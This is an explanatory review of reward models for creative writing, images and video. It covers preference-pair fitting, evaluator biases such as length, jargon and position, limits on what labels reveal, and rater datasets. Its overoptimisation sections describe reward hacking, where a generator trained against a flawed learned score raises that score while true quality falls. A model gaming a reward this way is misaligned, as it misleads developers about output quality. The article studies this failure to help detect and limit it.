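# Reward models for tasks without a right answer: evaluator bias in creative writing, images and video

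## How reward models work, and why stories and pictures have no answer key

A reward model scores the outputs of an AI system so that developers can train the system to produce outputs that score higher. The system being trained, which produces the text, image or video, is called the generator. In arithmetic, a few lines of code can do the scoring, because the answer to 17 + 26 is the string "43" and a program can mark every other string wrong. Two good stories for the same prompt may not share a sentence, and two good pictures of a harbour at dusk may differ in every pixel, so a program has no answer to check them against. Their scores have to come from the choices that people, or other models in their place, make when they compare outputs. People's choices depend on quality, but also on length, layout and the order in which the outputs appear, and a reward model trained on those choices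 learns to respond to all of these. Evaluator bias is the systematic influence on a verdict of anything other than the quality being judged.

Researchers call a task verifiable if a program can check its outputs against a correct answer, a test or a proof, and non-verifiable if it can't. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the reward for a verifiable task as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. They treat the distinction as a spectrum, with mathematics and code at one end, questions from many school subjects with looser answers in the middle, and creative writing and open conversation at the other end. Developers build their systems around the same division. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a released language model, describes one reward system for checkable tasks, with rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a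 separate reward model for all other tasks.

### Why comparison with a reference text fails

One way to avoid a learned score is to have a person write a reference story and measure how much of it the generator reproduces. Two older metrics work like this: BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

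Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, wₙ is the weight given to sequences of length n, and BP is a penalty for short outputs. BP equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the lengths of the output and the reference. Scoring by overlap with a reference is reasonable in translation because the source sentence tightly limits what a correct output can contain.

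A story prompt can be continued in many good ways, which *UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) calls the one-to-many problem. Its example starts with the line "Jack was at the bar." In the human-written reference, Jack finds a phone and returns it. A machine-written continuation in which he drinks too much, passes out and wakes to find over a hundred dollars missing makes sense, but scores only 0.14 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference. A muddled one, in which the bartender sends him home before he starts drinking, scores 0.20. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.03 over 400 five-sentence stories and 0.12 over 200 longer ones. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on 2,000 machine-written stories and found correlations of −0.02 and −0.05, which is effectively no relationship. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018)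 had already called overlap metrics "not useful" for its purpose because it was not trying to generate one particular story.

Some evidence favors overlap metrics, which score a text by how much wording it shares with reference texts. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), the best automatic metrics, some of them overlap-based, reached correlations of about 0.3 with human ratings of individual stories. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and used strong language models to write five references for each. BLEU, an overlap metric, gave the higher score to the user's preferred answer 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters did so 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and always choosing the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of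 the time.

Much of that success comes from prompts that do have something like an answer key. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English, and the better answer shared the figure 6.1 and the language headings with the reference. But answer keys can't be the whole explanation, because BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. When Chang and colleagues trained a generator with BLEU as its reward, it scored 66.7 on a set of creative tasks, against 67.2 for one trained with a reward model. Those scores came from a language model, not people, so they are weak evidence about stories. The safest conclusion is that overlap with a single human reference fails to rank stories, while overlap with several strong references carries some information, though nobody has established how useful it is for fiction.

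### From preference pairs to a score

The usual alternative is to learn the score from comparisons. The generator produces two or more outputs for each of many prompts, and human raters pick the better of two. Each choice yields a preference pair. Developers fit a reward model to these pairs, then train the generator to score higher on it. They often repeat the process with the improved generator's outputs.

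The pairs can also come from unpaid readers' votes on stories written by people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to prompts and vote on them. It excludes stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose votes differ by less than 25%. It also requires the winning story to have been posted later, so that its lead can't be due to having been visible for longer. This left 43,827 pairs for training.

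Fitting requires a link between scores and choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives output A the score rA and output B the score rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

and the loss on a pair in which the rater did pick A is −log P(A over B). Suppose two stories currently score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that A wins is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A. Had the rater chose B instead, the loss would be 1.17, because the model had given that outcome only a 31% chance. Training changes the scores in proportion to the surprise. With the label "A", one step of size 1 taken directly on the scores raises A by 0.31 and lowers B by 0.31, which widens the gap to 1.42 and lifts the predicted probability to about 0.81. In practice the step changes the network's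 weights, so the scores of every similar story move as well.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding five to every score for a given prompt doesn't change any prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The label also records only which story won, not why.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train a reward model on people's choices between short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries in 2020, and Long Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general instructions in 2022. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Also in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues reduced the amount of human feedback it needs by having a language model supply some of the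 feedback.

### Scalar models, generative models and judges

A scalar reward model gives each output it evaluates a single number. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes the typical one as a language model that produces a score instead of text. Fein and colleagues built one by adding a linear layer to the last internal state of an existing language model and retraining all the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss.

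A generative reward model is a language model trained to read the prompt and, usually, both candidates, and then write a verdict. The verdict may be just the letter A or B, or the model may write out its reasoning first. The one in *Writing-Zero* generates principles suited to the two texts, then a critique, and then two scores between 0 and 10. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) favour this design in *Rewarding Creativity*, arguing that a single number cannot express a story's several dimensions, such as plot coherence, character and originality. The training algorithm still needs a number, though. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the developers convert its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate.

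A judge is a general-purpose model that follows evaluation instructions in its prompt and has not been trained specifically to evaluate. Fein and colleagues had their judges write an explanation before giving a verdict, showed them each pair of stories in both orders, and averaged the results. Researchers can also skip the written verdict and use the probability that the model assigns to "A" or "B" as the next word.

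These designs are vulnerable to different biases. A scalar model usually scores one output at a time, so display order cannot affect it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a study of typed decision models, left out reward models because five of its nine bias tests reorder the responses or refer to them by label, which doesn't apply when a model scores a single response. Order can affect generative models and judges that are given two outputs together. Length and style can bias all three designs.

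A reward model for pictures takes both the prompt and the image as input. In one design, separate networks turn each into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Another design cuts the picture into patches, converts them into the same kind of vectors that represent words, and feeds them with the prompt into a vision-language model, which outputs a score or a written verdict. A video scorer does the same with a sample of frames, so it misses movement that falls between them. The training labels are again choices between two outputs for the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the same. A single number therefore has to reflect both how well the picture matches the prompt and how good it looks.

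### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't train the generator. The generator produces n outputs, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Fein and colleagues had language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst story in each set.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, the generator produces a group of outputs for one prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so four stories scored 1, 2, 3 and 6 receive values of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes outputs with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, with limits on how much the generator can change in one step. Subtracting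 the mean removes a bias that raises all four scores equally, but a bias towards the longest story remains, and training reinforces it with every prompt.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate score. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces each output's score with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the generator now assigns to the output, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap between them. The offline version reuses a fixed set of pairs. In the online version, the generator keeps writing new pairs and a reward model labels them, so the reward model must handle text that drifts away from its training data. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the online version to stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

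Researchers also use reward model scores to filter training data. Jia and colleagues scored 30,000 pairs of written texts with a scalar model and kept about 10,000 in which the winner scored high and led the other text by a wide margin. They then trained their generative reward model on those pairs, so the scalar model's preferences influenced what the generative model learned.

Finally, leaderboards rank generators. A judge compares outputs from two generators over many prompts, and the organisers report the share of wins or fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, this time with one score for each generator.

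### How a bias passes from one evaluator to the next

Three evaluators appear in all this: the rater, the reward model and the judge. Each learns from, or stands in for, another.

The best-documented step is the transfer of preferences from raters to reward models. In the pairs of Reddit stories used by Fein and colleagues, the longer story won 65% of the time before they balanced the data. A reward model trained on the unbalanced data picked the longer story in most cases. Readers may have had good reasons to prefer the longer stories, but we can't tell from the votes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used collection of preference data for chat assistants. When only one of two answers used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

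The Bradley-Terry formula shows how a 54.4% preference for jargon can grow. If jargon were the only difference between two answers, its fitted bonus would be log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Best-of-n selection takes whichever output scores higher, so even this small bonus would make the answer with jargon win every time against an otherwise equal one. Consistent with this, reward models trained on this collection disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues had rewritten to differ mainly in jargon. The evidence on lists is less clear because people also favoured them in the rewritten pairs.

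Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that the raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites findings that raters favour text to which an untuned language model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that estimated their preferences perfectly would also favour conventional text.

When a judge's verdicts are used as training labels, the reward model learns the judge's biases too. Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write sample critiques for their reward model and found that it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. They swapped the order of every pair and kept only those on which the verdict matched the known label in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000 pairs. Li and colleagues started with about 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters and added pairs on which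 several judges agreed in both orders. Such filters catch a bias towards the first position, but they miss any preference that all the judges share, because the judges still agree with one another.

A generator can be several training steps removed from human judgments. Raychev and colleagues trained a large model on Reddit votes, used it to relabel story pairs, trained smaller reward models on the new labels, and used those to train generators. The large model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and one of the smaller models agreed with the large one on 83% of the same pairs. From those two figures alone, the smaller model's agreement with the votes could be anywhere from 62% to 96%.

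Checking a judge against people doesn't establish that it is reliable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if the human labels are faulty, high agreement with them may only mean that the judge has the same faults.

A bias that training adds to a model's writing may not appear in its judging. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small language models through the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and tested each stage both as a writer of short stories and as a judge of them. The stories became more predictable. Surprise per token, measured with a model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. As judges, the same models hardly changed in their preference for predictable stories. The estimated increase was under one percentage point, although with only ten prompts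 the data can't rule out an increase of up to about five points on the most different pairs. Story length and display order did come to affect their verdicts more.

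## What theory says preference labels can and cannot reveal

Developers want to know not only which output a rater chose, but also how good each output was, which part of the chosen output made the rater prefer it, and how many other people would have made the same choice. They infer these things from many preference pairs taken together. More data improves only some of these inferences, and theory can show which ones.

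### Scores mean something only where raters made comparisons

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, and raters normally compare outputs for the same prompt, their choices do not constrain how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Two bad stories can produce the same label and the same score gap as two excellent ones. When developers apply a fixed cut-off, as Jia and colleagues did when they kept only pairs whose winner scored high, whether a story passes depends partly on how the network happens to generalise across prompts, which the labels do not constrain.

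The comparisons must also link the items to one another. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that labels determine the scores, up to a shared constant, only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If raters compare poems only with poems and stories only with stories, their labels don't support any ranking of a poem against a story.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fitted score is when nobody assumes in advance that a true quality score exists. If the winning and losing outputs for a prompt are statistically independent of each other, the score of an output y is

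r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

where p₊ is the frequency of y among winners and p₋ its frequency among losers. A type of story that makes up 30% of winners and 20% of losers gets log 1.5, or about 0.41. Some developers build pairs by taking every winner from a strong generator and every loser from a weak one. The score then measures whatever distinguishes the two generators, which could be quality or could be a habit of punctuation.

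Independence fails if, for example, someone produced the winner by editing the loser. The fit then converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each kind of pair weighted by how often it occurs. Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation with 131,072 comparisons. The predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average when the simulated choices did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, compared with 2.8 points when they did. By then, more data reduced the error only slightly.

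The same paper tested how well a reward model trained on one mix of pairs carries over to another. It trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public collection, and tested them all on general instruction-following answers. The model trained on pairs from the test collection agreed with the test labels 82.2% of the time. Two trained on collections that emphasise safety reached 74.0% and 74.8%. The fourth reached 78.4% because its pairs covered more of the differences that mattered in the test, even though its scores separated the answers least. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people, but they do show how much agreement with the test labels drops when a model is trained on pairs from a different collection.

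Visual reward models face a similar problem. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, consider a model that learns to recognise an attribute, such as an oil-painting look, from real images. Generated images may look unlike anything in its training set. Real images with the attribute also differ from those without it in subject, scene and composition, and the model can learn those differences instead.

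### One bit for a whole story

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) describes this limitation in teaching robots, where a person has to watch two complete movements to provide that one bit. Likewise, the 43,827 training pairs that Fein and colleagues drew from Reddit hold at most 43,827 bits of preference information, or about 5.5 kilobytes.

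Noise reduces this further. If a rater picks the better of two stories with probability p, and either was equally likely to be better, the label conveys 1 − H(p) bits about which one was, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.75 that comes to 0.19 bits. If we assume, only for this calculation, that the Reddit votes were right about quality three times in four, the whole collection would hold about one kilobyte of information on which stories are better. A reward model can still learn a lot from it, because the underlying language model already represents plot, tone and grammar. Training only has to select among distinctions the model already represents, which also makes it easy to select a wrong one that fits the labels nearly as well.

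A preference label applies to the whole output. If a 900-word story wins because of its last paragraph, training raises the reward model's score for the entire text, including its slack middle section and its use of the present tense. The model can separate these features only if other pairs contain one without the other. If vivid detail always comes with greater length in the training data, no number of such pairs will show which one raters liked. Similarly, a label on a ten-second video doesn't identify the two seconds in which a hand bent the wrong way.

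*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences over complete runs of simulated agents, and suggests that the resulting uncertainty about which steps deserved credit may have caused the noise in its results. Comparing shorter segments eases this problem, and Christiano and colleagues used short clips in 2017. Shorter segments are less useful for fiction, because a reader who sees only the ending can't judge whether it resolves what came earlier.

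Finer labels can carry more information. With four possible answers, such as "better", "slightly better", "slightly worse" and "worse", the maximum rises to two bits per label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that developers who merge "better" with "slightly better" before training discard information that raters already provided.

### Three raters and one score

Preference data usually come from many people, but the standard reward model's input doesn't include who supplied each label. The following illustration has three raters and four stories for one prompt: one spare, one ornate, one comic and one conventional.

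| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | spare | conventional | ornate | comic |
| Rater 2 | ornate | conventional | comic | spare |
| Rater 3 | comic | conventional | spare | ornate |

If every rater judges every pair, the conventional story wins six of its nine comparisons and each of the other three wins four. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives the conventional story a score of log 2, or 0.69, and the others a score of 0. The reward model therefore gives the highest score to a story that is nobody's favourite, and scores the other three equally even though every rater has firm and different views about them.

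The labels don't show whether this compromise is a good one. Suppose each rater would give the four stories 10, 4, 3 and 2 points for enjoyment, in order of preference. The conventional story then averages 4 and each of the others averages 5, so the reward model has picked the worst story for the group. The labels would be the same if the points were 10, 9, 1 and 0, but the conventional story would then average 9 and the others about 3.7.

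Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model's fitted scores rank outputs by their average win rate against the alternatives when the model's input omits something that affects the choices, such as the rater's identity. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count, for instance by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

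The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up. Suppose instead that the training data only compare the spare story with the ornate one and the ornate story with the comic one. Two of the three raters prefer the spare story in the first pair, and two prefer the ornate story in the second. The reward model then predicts that the spare story beats the comic one 80% of the time, even though two of the three raters prefer the comic story.

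Reward models can detect signs of missing context if they output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on chat data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the models on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% on the two combined.

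### A small bias that grows as generators improve

Even a reward model with one fixed and modest bias can become less useful without changing at all. The numbers in this example are invented. Every story has a quality q and an irrelevant trait a, say the rarity of its vocabulary. Both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and are independent of each other. The reward model has learned the score

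r = q + 0.5a

For two stories drawn at random, the probability that r and q put them in the same order is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, with ρ = σ_q / √(σ_q² + 0.25σ_a²)

where σ_q and σ_a are the standard deviations of quality and the trait, and ρ is the correlation between q and r. The formula comes from a simple picture. Plot the difference in quality between the two stories on one axis and the difference in the trait on the other, each in units of its own spread. Every direction from the centre is then equally likely. The score and the quality disagree only in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ, so the probability of disagreement is arccos(ρ)/π.

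With both standard deviations at 1, ρ is 1/√1.25, or 0.894. Each wedge spans 26.6 degrees and the two together fill 14.8% of the circle, so the reward model orders about 85% of pairs correctly. If the generators improve until nearly all their stories are competent, and the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.3, ρ falls to 0.3/√0.34, or 0.514. Each wedge then widens to 59 degrees, and the share of pairs ordered correctly drops to about 67%.

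Selection makes the change more visible. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the highest r of 100 therefore raises each component of the score by an average of 2.51 times its correlation with r, measured in that component's standard deviations.

| Best of 100 by r | Rise in q, in its own standard deviations | Rise in a, in its own standard deviations |
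|---|---|---|
| Spread of quality 1 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Spread of quality 0.3 | 1.29 | 2.15 |

In the second case the winner is mainly a story with rare words. On the original scale its gain in quality is only 0.39.

An agreement figure therefore depends on both the reward model and the pool of outputs. Raychev and colleagues likewise warn that their reference judge's agreement with votes on human-written stories doesn't establish that its preferences are reliable on stories a generator writes later in training. The 85% and 67% also measure agreement with true quality, which nobody can observe outside an invented example. If the raters shared the taste for rare words and chose according to r, held-out agreement with their labels would be 100% in both pools.

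### The overoptimisation curves

In the example, choosing harder by r wastes effort on the trait but never lowers quality. Experiments have found that quality can fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a generator is optimised harder against a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised generators against the smaller models and scored the results with the reference judge.

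They measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised generator and the original. It is 0 when the two give every output the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 100 costs about 3.6. With d as the square root of the divergence, the reference judge's score R followed two formulas:

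Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β the eventual loss. The reference score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs past this peak, where the learned reward keeps rising while the reference score falls.

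Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Optimizing against larger reward models led to smaller losses in true quality. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

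Both studies measured quality with a model. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out a second source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people want. For stories and pictures, that gap may be the larger error, so the curves are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how far a story generator can safely be optimized.

Gao and colleagues also explained why simple noise could not cause the decline in quality. If the learned score is true quality plus independent normal noise, the share of any gain in score that reflects quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). In the example above, that share falls from 80% to 26%, but it is never negative. They suggested that the decline may come from a pattern that holds in the training data but not outside it. For example, if longer answers are better only up to some length, the reward model may learn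 that longer is always better, and the generator will then produce answers beyond that length.

### When quality actually turns down

Later theory has shown that the rise and fall is one of several possible outcomes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n never picks the wrong sample if the reward model's only error is a constant offset. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four outcomes as selection gets stronger: quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start.

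Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, identify what decides between them. Rank all outputs for a prompt by the reward model's score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at quantile u, where u = 1 is the top. Best-of-n then delivers an expected quality of

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is concentrated near u = 1. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Expected quality V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and V never has more turning points than Q. Khalaf and colleagues claim a stronger result, that quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point whatever the true reward. The function Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ is a counterexample, because expected quality rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 25 and reaches 0.92 at n = 1,000. Developers who stop increasing n at the first decline could therefore miss a later gain.

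Whether Q bends down at the top depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors are independent of quality and very large ones are sufficiently rare, as in a normal distribution, harder optimisation can raise true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones occasionally occur, a generator can earn an enormous reward without being any better than it was at the start. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent this, because producing a rare, vastly overrated output slightly more often barely increases the divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found the same rise and collapse in simulations with heavy-tailed rewards and KL control.

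Gui and colleagues add two cases in which quality has an upper limit. Under Laplace errors, which fall between normal and heavy-tailed ones, quality levels off below the best attainable level. Normal errors also become harmful if they are largest for bad outputs, because the very highest scores then go mostly to bad outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores. In simulations, this made best-of-n perform worse than random choice, and in one failing condition the reward model still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. Conversely, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a reward model that correctly ranks only the top tenth of outputs and misgrades the rest comes close to ideal performance at moderate divergence.

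How this applies to creative work is unknown. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two public reward models and found no clear heavy tails, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues found few failures in real data, all of them in code generation. They could draw the curve Q only because their tasks had checkable answers. Drawing Q for a set of poems would require trusted quality scores for the poems that the reward model scores highest.

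More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, if rewards are normally distributed, the gain in true reward grows at most in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only 1.4. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge, the bound's formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward in the main test. Log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit about equally well, and both fit far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The bound assumes that every label is a noisy reading of one true reward, so a bias shared by all raters would count as part of that reward.

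### Is there a common standard to recover?

All of this theory assumes that a work has a true quality, which the score can approach. Psychologists who study creativity have a practical defence of that assumption. Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, published in 1982, asks people familiar with a field to rate works from it, without giving them criteria. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, explains that the judges may be unable to say why a work is creative, but if they agree that it is, their agreement can serve as the measure. Experts have agreed closely on stories and poems by schoolchildren. Cseh and Jeffries report in *A scattered CAT* that the technique has become a "gold standard" for creativity research, but add that choices of procedure affect its reliability.

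On one view, the problem with preference data is mostly who supplies them. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) reports an experiment in which crowd workers ranked the best group of poems lowest and the worst group highest. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to consistently prefer the worse poems, and on this view paying for experts would fix that.

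The opposing view is that no single score should exist. *Position* (2025) argues that aligning image generators to one universal idea of beauty narrows artistic expression. Its evidence includes a reward model that preferred clean images to deliberately unattractive ones, even when the prompt asked for an unattractive image. Someone can legitimately want a blurred, grainy photograph, and a score that marks it down overrides that aim.

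The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amabile's judges rate works within a field they know, so their agreement is strongest as evidence for a standard within that field. It doesn't imply that one score can cover horror, haiku and advertising. The judges may also agree more because they were taught similar things than because they perceive the same quality, and experts who can tell a child's best story from the worst may still disagree about two accomplished ones. The argument against a universal score is strongest where the prompt states what the user wants, such as a grainy photograph. A reward model that ignores this has failed to follow the request, and a critic can say so without denying that some grainy photographs are better than others.

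Pooled labels cannot show whether raters disagree because of noise or because their tastes differ. Suppose raters choose story A over story B two times in three. Perhaps they all apply the same standard but perceive it through noise, so that each rater picks A with probability 2/3. Pooling is then appropriate, since Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every output. Or perhaps two thirds of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, in which case pooling imposes the majority's taste on everyone. In both cases two randomly chosen raters agree 56% of the time. The cases can be distinguished only if the same person judges the same pair twice without remembering the first answer. The two answers always match if tastes are divided, but match only 56% of the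 time if raters share a standard. Datasets built from Reddit vote totals can't provide this test because the totals don't identify the voters.

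## What studies of raters show about cost, disagreement and coarse feedback

Unlike Reddit's vote totals, some image datasets record which user made each choice. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes a dataset collected through a public web application. Users type a prompt, compare two generated images and pick one or declare a tie, and the application logs the choice under an anonymous user number. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) later fitted a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding back 50 pairs per user for testing. Distinguishing firm tastes from careless clicks would still require repeated judgements.

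### What a label costs

Five raters earned $30 an hour in *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), and three of them labelled every item. At that rate, one judgement costs 25 cents if comparing two pictures takes half a minute, which is only a guess. Reading two 900-word stories at 240 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes, so comparing them costs $3.75, fifteen times as much. This probably helps to explain why image researchers hire raters to produce labels by the hundred thousand, while Fein and colleagues used Reddit votes for stories.

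Time is easier to document. *ImageReward* (2023) reports that two months of annotation covered 8,878 prompts and yielded 136,892 pairs, about 15 per prompt. Raters ranked the images for each prompt, and a ranking of six images implies 15 pairs. This saves labour, but the 15 labels are not independent. Six images have 720 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 9.5 bits, compared with up to 15 bits for 15 independent binary labels.

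Training raters adds to the cost. The raters for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which introduced the dataset HPDv2, went through an orientation, and checkers then tested their work. For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) hired a specialised company and gave its staff a manual with definitions and more than ten examples for each judgement. Candidates for *HPSv3* (2025), the source of the dataset HPDv3, took an entry test. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 image pairs, with a convergence rate of 80%, and each candidate had to match their labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set.

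A candidate who guesses passes such a test 0.6% of the time. One who agrees with the artists' labels on 70% of pairs passes 24% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% passes 63% of the time. So the test keeps out careless people, but also many careful people whose taste differs from the artists'.

| Dataset | Labels | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pick-a-Pic* | Over 500,000 choices at first; 851,293 pairs in version 2 | Users of a web application | Which image they preferred for their own prompt | One user judges each pair |
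| ImageRewardDB, from *ImageReward* | 136,892 pairs | Recruits of an annotation company, most with college-level education | Alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, then a ranking by preference | – |
| HPDv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* | About 798,000 choices on 434,000 pairs | People without training in art | Overall preference | Lower when the two generators are similar in quality |
| HPDv3, from *HPSv3* | 1.17 million pairs | People who passed the entry test, plus Midjourney users on Discord | Aesthetics, match with the prompt and coherence | Training used only pairs above 95% confidence, apart from the Midjourney data |
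| Video part of Xu and colleagues | 2 million yes/no answers on 33,000 videos | Trained staff of a specialised company | 64 questions about each video | 89.3% on single answers |

The sizes of Pick-a-Pic's second version and of HPDv2 come from *FestDPO* (2026), which trains image generators on preference pairs.

### Different questions, different agreement

Raters for different datasets answer different questions, which can change the image they prefer. Suppose a prompt asks for a red bicycle, and the choice is between a plain red bicycle and a beautiful blue one. Raters for ImageRewardDB scored "alignment", the match with the prompt, just before ranking the images, so the colour would be fresh in their minds. Raters for HPDv2 gave one overall preference, which according to the paper may reflect "image-text alignment and visual attractiveness", and each rater decided how to weigh the two.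 A Pick-a-Pic user wrote the prompt and knows what it left unsaid, perhaps that the colour hardly mattered. A reward model trained on one of these datasets can therefore disagree with the labels in another even if nobody made a mistake.

The agreement figures are not comparable either. The 89.3% in *VisionReward* is for single yes/no questions, many of which are easy. If nine answers in ten were "yes", two raters answering at random in that proportion would still agree 82% of the time. The actual answers were uneven enough that Xu and colleagues rebalanced them before training.

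Scores on a scale have the same weakness. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three raters scored each image from 1 to 5. All three gave the same score for about 25% of images, and their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%. The second figure overstates their agreement, because the scores cluster around the middle of the scale. If raters picked scores at random, choosing 3 50% of the time, 2 and 4 20% each, and 1 and 5 5% each, all three scores would still be within one point of each other 58% of the time.

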